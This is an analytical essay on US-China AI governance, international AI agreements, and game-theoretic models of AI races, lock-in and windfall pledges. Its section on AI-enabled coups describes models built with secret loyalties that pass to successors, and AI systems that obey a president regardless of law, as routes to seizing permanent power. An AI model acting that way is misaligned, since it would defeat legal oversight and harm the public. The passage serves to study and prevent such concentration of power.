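The United States leads in AI by most measures. A UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

#### The United States

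In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), presents this as choosing national sovereignty over global governance.

A leading state should refuse binding oversight if it expects to stay ahead, or if it fears falling behind but doubts that any overseer could restrain China. The American government's refusal doesn't by itself show which reason it has, and it may simply dislike international bodies. Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control", an objection that would apply to almost any overseer, whichever country was ahead.

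The United States has preferred arrangements that leave it free to change its policy. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, is based on a non-binding declaration that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026.

#### China

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). More countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined later that month, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

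China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members by then. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, so it still needed two more after China's.

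The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO would deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, helping members build expertise, and coordinating standards. None of them involves inspecting a laboratory or stopping a model. Its council would try to reach consensus but could otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Members could therefore outvote China, but China could leave after giving a year's notice.

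Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce legally binding rules. Even then, it would not be binding oversight as defined earlier, because China could end its obligations by leaving. For now, China gives up very little by sponsoring WAICO, and it gains a headquarters in Shanghai and influence over standards.

At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A state with far less computing power than its rival has reason to want limits on the most powerful systems, since they would restrain its rival more. But if China expects to overtake the United States, it would expect those limits to eventually restrain China most. Its response to a proposal for inspecting leading laboratories in both countries would therefore be much better evidence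 of whether it would accept oversight than its support for safeguards in general.

#### What the two have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have found some things they can both accept. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held talks on AI even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026) that they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Such a channel could help both sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, whoever is ahead, and it doesn't limit what either can build.

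After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

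It resembles a statement on nuclear weapons that Presidents Xi and Biden made in 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement wasn't a formal agreement, and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. That made it easy to issue, because neither side had to trust the other, but it also left both without protection if the other changed its mind.

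#### Middle powers and the UN

Most other governments are followers, and many seem to want access to AI more than control over it. All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups' was safety. That makes sense if governments fear being left out more than they fear what the AI leaders will build. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips and AI capabilities as concentrated in the United States and China, to the disadvantage of many other countries.

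The Dialogue can't order anyone to do anything, and the General Assembly has so far arranged only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel that advises it has deliberately avoided recommending policies.

Signing an international AI agreement can commit a government to very little. Kazakhstan, for example, joined America's Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed China's WAICO agreement three weeks later. Signing up to both is a sensible way for a country that is behind in AI to keep its options open, but it would be much harder if either placed real limits on its members.

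European governments have gone furthest towards binding themselves. The Council of Europe, which also created the human rights convention, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, unlike earlier international texts on AI, though the negotiators made compromises to reach agreement.

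Those compromises weaken the treaty as insurance against a hostile successor. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and a successor might classify its surveillance that way. The treaty also has no court of its own to hear individuals' complaints. No state had ratified it by August 2026, according to Magliveras. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2025) set out the terms on which the EU would join. The United States signed under Biden, two months before the 2024 election, but a signature without ratification doesn't oblige his successor to carry out the treaty.

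### Which proposals would bind their sponsors?

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Would it limit what they can do? | How could they escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Yes, but only after controls were working | Stop before the final stage |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | European states | Yes, outside national security | Don't ratify it, or withdraw |
| WAICO | China | Barely, as it stands | Leave after a year's notice |
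| Pax Silica | United States | No | Ignore the declaration |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | UN members generally | No | They have no obligations to escape |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | United States and China | Only if they choose to follow it | Change their policy |

The European treaty is the only current proposal that would put substantial legal limits on its sponsors' own use of AI, and its sponsors don't lead in AI development. Like the human rights convention, the treaty is aimed mainly at how governments treat people within their own borders. Neither leading state has offered anything comparable to the final stage of Baruch's plan, in which the country with the most powerful technology would have given it up.

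## What if the winner of an AI race never has to give up power?

Political insurance is useful only if the losing side survives as an organised group, has some hope of governing again, and can turn to an institution that the winner will obey. *Lock-in*, in which a winner gains control so complete that its rivals can never return, would remove these conditions. Nobody has used AI to achieve it, but some researchers think that AI much more capable than people could make it possible. Even a modest chance of permanent control changes what an incumbent has reason to accept.

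### How AI could keep a winner in power

A ruler who wants to ignore a court needs officials to carry out the illegal order and soldiers not to intervene, and any of them might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that even dictators have depended on this kind of cooperation, and that AI able to do the jobs of officials and soldiers would end that dependence.

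A president could staff the government with AI systems that obey only the president. A company's chief executive could have a secret loyalty built into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors until some of the successors controlled military drones. A few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack an army's equipment. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

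An entrenched rule, such as one requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to abolish a court, works because enough officials would refuse to help a president who abolished the court with only half the votes. If AI systems follow the president's orders whatever the law says, even a well-drafted rule may give the loser no protection.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. If AI does most valuable work, people can no longer pressure a government by striking. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to care what ordinary taxpayers want, as has happened in some oil-rich countries. Events may also move too fast for people to follow without AI systems that filter the news, and those systems may be biased.

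In Hadshar's scenario for the United States, elections continue. But biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Blue and Red could keep alternating in office even after losing the power to hurt each other, which had made restraint worthwhile. The usual measures of political competition, such as the opposition's share of seats, wouldn't show the change.

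Earlier tyrannies fell partly because they had rivals. Hadshar points out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single power that ruled the whole world would have no rival to defeat it. If several powers remained, they might still divide the world's resources and have AI systems enforce the deal forever, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible.

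### Reasons to doubt lock-in

A lead in AI may not last long enough to make the winner's power permanent. Mythos is an Anthropic model that can help people attack computer systems. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, predicts that competitors and eventually freely available models will catch up with it, as they have with earlier models. Several developers with similar models could keep one another in check. But the post also warns that as these abilities spread, a smaller group can disrupt a country at a critical moment.

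Forethought gives reasons why a lead might grow instead. The leader could buy up chips, sabotage its competitors or lobby for restrictions on them. AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap further. Developers also use new models internally for months before releasing them, so comparing public models doesn't show how far ahead the leader is.

The leader depends on other countries and companies too. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines from a single Dutch company. A leader that tried to seize permanent control could lose these supplies, though this would matter less if it already had plenty of chips, because those would keep running for years.

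Nearly everyone would lose from lock-in, including most people who are powerful now, so they have a reason to prevent it. Hadshar told Qureshi that this is the best objection to her view, but that these people might still fail to act together. They could mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption, or notice it too late. A war or mass unemployment might distract them, and investors who were getting very rich might not want to resist. She said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never became more capable than it was when they spoke.

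Winning may also be worth less than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. But this restrains only incumbents who accept the argument, because an incumbent acts on what it believes victory would bring.

### What a chance of permanent control does to restraint

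We can add lock-in to the earlier repeated game, in which the winner of each election takes 0.7 of the benefits if both parties respect the court and all of them if they don't. Each party has an even chance of winning each election, the discount factor is 0.9, and the figures are again only illustrative.

An incumbent that respects the court gets a satisfaction of 0.84 this term and expects 0.69 in each later term, which adds up to about 7.07. Suppose that by defying the court it would also get a single chance, q, of permanent control. It would get 1 this term. If it succeeded, it would get 1 in every later term too, which is worth 9 today. If it failed, the parties would alternate without restraint, which is worth 4.5. Its expected total is therefore

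1 + 9q + 4.5(1 − q) = 5.5 + 4.5q

This is more than 7.07 once q passes about 0.35. In the basic game, an evenly matched party keeps the bargain if it is patient enough. Here, the incumbent should defy the court if its chance of permanent control is above about 38%, however much it cares about the future.

The incumbent also has to consider what its rival might do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival will take permanent control next term unless the incumbent takes it first, and that a failed attempt by the incumbent doesn't change that chance. The next table shows what happens as permanent exclusion from power gets worse. A value of 0 means the excluded side gets no benefits, and negative values represent prison or persecution.

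| Satisfaction in each term of exclusion | Gain from an overseer that makes permanent control impossible for both sides | Chance of success above which the incumbent should try to take permanent control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 23% |
| −1 | 3.05 | 17% |
| −3 | 6.65 | 11% |

In the second row, for example, an incumbent that shows restraint without an overseer expects 0.84 + 9 × (0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1), or about 4.02. With the overseer it would expect 7.07.

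Harsher exclusion from power therefore makes an incumbent want protection more, but also makes it more willing to seize power first. If an attempt has a 15% chance of success, the incumbent should hold back if exclusion would be worth −1 a term, but not if it would be worth −3. In the second case, it can safely hold back only if it trusts the overseer to stop its rival.

The overseer has to prevent lock-in, because nobody can retaliate once it has happened. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants developers to share their most powerful systems with several independent groups. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try.

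Government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power, but Hadshar told Qureshi that it could also make it easier for the government to do so. She is wary of putting all AI development into a single international project for a similar reason. She prefers an international body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, that hires several competing developers.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

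An agreement is easier to reach while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose Blue and Red are about to race, and each has an even chance of winning permanent control. The winner gets 1 in every term, which is worth 10 today, and the loser gets nothing, so racing is worth 5 to each. A binding agreement to show restraint would be worth about 6.92 to each, so both should sign it.

This depends on both sides disliking risk. A side that was indifferent to risk would value the race and the agreement equally, at 5. But if the race had a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that left both sides with nothing, racing would be worth only 4.5, so even that side should sign.

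If Blue's chance of winning rises above about 69%, it is better off racing than accepting equal terms, but the two sides could still make a deal. Suppose Blue has an 80% chance, so that racing is worth 8 to Blue and 2 to Red. A deal giving Blue 70% of the benefits in every term and Red 30% would be worth about 8.4 to Blue and 5.5 to Red. Waiting makes the deal less equal, but rules it out only if one side is nearly certain to win or nobody can enforce it. The United States was already ahead when it offered the Baruch Plan, which would have let it keep its bombs until the last stage.

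The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the more general argument in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. People would like to be free to impose costs on others, but they expect to bear such costs more often than they impose them, so they accept rules that limit everyone. A person who could reasonably expect to be dictator would foresee no such costs from other people's decisions, and would lack this reason to accept limits.

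Buchanan and Tullock also explain how strict the rules should be. Requiring more people to agree makes each person safer from harmful decisions, but bargaining takes longer. People should accept very slow procedures where a bad decision could hurt them severely. By that reasoning, putting a country's military AI under a single command should require much wider agreement than approving a routine safety test.

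The *veil of uncertainty* in this argument is people's actual uncertainty about their future positions. A post at Econlib contrasts it with the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people imagine that they don't know their place in society. In Buchanan's standard example, drivers can agree on who should pay for accidents because they don't know whether they will cause one or be the victim.

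Forethought thinks that even today's most powerful leaders are uncertain enough to have good reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups. The economist Bryan Caplan is sceptical of such arguments, claiming in *Magna Carta Club* that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. If he is right, the leading AI companies and states will try to write rules that protect their lead. The example above suggests that they would accept fair rules only if they thought they could well lose, though they wouldn't have to be completely ignorant of their prospects.

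Another way to agree early is to pass a law now that takes effect later. LawAI, a research institute, proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety rule would apply only once AI could cheaply check whether companies were complying. In its example, the Commerce Secretary would first have to find that a system could identify which models the rule covered, with error rates of no more than 1% and at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model.

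Supporters of regulation would agree to wait until a trigger was met, and opponents would agree in advance to accept regulation after that. An incumbent would give up almost nothing at first, which should make it readier to sign. LawAI admits that a government opposed to regulation could delay the finding that the trigger had been met. To protect an incumbent after it loses power, the agreement would need a trigger that its successor couldn't delay.

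### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Uncertainty may make the race safer too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

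The teams also differ in *enmity*, or how bad a rival's success is for a team. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is half as bad. The table shows what the model's formulas give in four cases. Each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 in the first three rows, and between 0 and 0.5 in the last, where cutting corners on safety has more effect on who wins.

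| Case | Disaster risk if no team knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, cutting corners matters more | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. When the teams know every team's ability, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, because otherwise the second team would cut its own safety to overtake it. For example, if enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.3.

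This strengthens the case for agreeing early, but it creates a problem for enforcement. Inspectors who check whether both sides are keeping an agreement may also reveal who is ahead. If the agreement then collapsed, rivals who had learned they were nearly level could be in a more dangerous race than before.

Later models are more favourable to openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck, so the better-placed state doesn't always win. In their model, states compete less when they learn that their abilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Overall, the race is safer when every state knows everyone's abilities than when each knows only its own, except when a small lead makes victory very likely, as it could in a race for permanent control.

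*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also lets rivals respond to each other. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and slow down to let safety research catch up when it is high. In between, they might do either. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

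In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic because its firms can respond to each other, as AI companies do. But neither firm can permanently force the other out. If a hidden lead could bring permanent control, a rival might discover it too late to respond, which would make early inspection even more valuable.

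Openness could also make the side that is behind more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose unsafe development. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, predicts that a state that is behind will usually avoid a risky technology until it catches up, unless the rivalry is bitter and the state is fairly capable.

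One remedy is to give the weaker side something in return for holding back. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When winning is very valuable, this prevents a race only if the gap between leader and rival is neither too large nor too small. Rivals may therefore have a limited time to make such a deal.

### Pledging the winnings in advance

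AI companies could make losing the race less damaging by agreeing early to share the winner's profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that companies commit to donating part of any enormous profits from AI for the benefit of humanity. A company would owe nothing on annual profits of up to 0.1% of world output. It would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

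A company that made $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion that year. But if it had only a 1% chance of making that much, signing in 2019 would have cost it an expected $649 million in present value. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this pledge to the racing model. In the second row of the table above, two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and abilities between 0 and 2. Without a pledge, each expects a payoff of about 0.58, where winning safely counts as 1 and a disaster as 0. Suppose both pledge all their winnings, and regard giving them away as 30% as bad as a disaster. The winner then does no better than the loser, so neither has any reason to skimp on safety. The risk of disaster falls from 23% to zero, and each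 firm's expected payoff rises to 0.7.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms which signed early would have no reason to leave once they knew their positions. But under their formulas, with a pledge this strong, a firm that turned out to be more than 0.35 ahead would prefer no pledge at all. It would expect over 0.7 without the pledge, because it could be fairly safe and still win. In this example, the leader would be that far ahead about 68% of the time.

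The clause also covers only money, so a company that kept its promise could still use its AI to dominate politics. A company with that much power might be able to ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that careful drafting probably can't stop a company determined to break its commitment. A pledge to share the winnings therefore needs an enforcer that remains stronger than the winner after the race.
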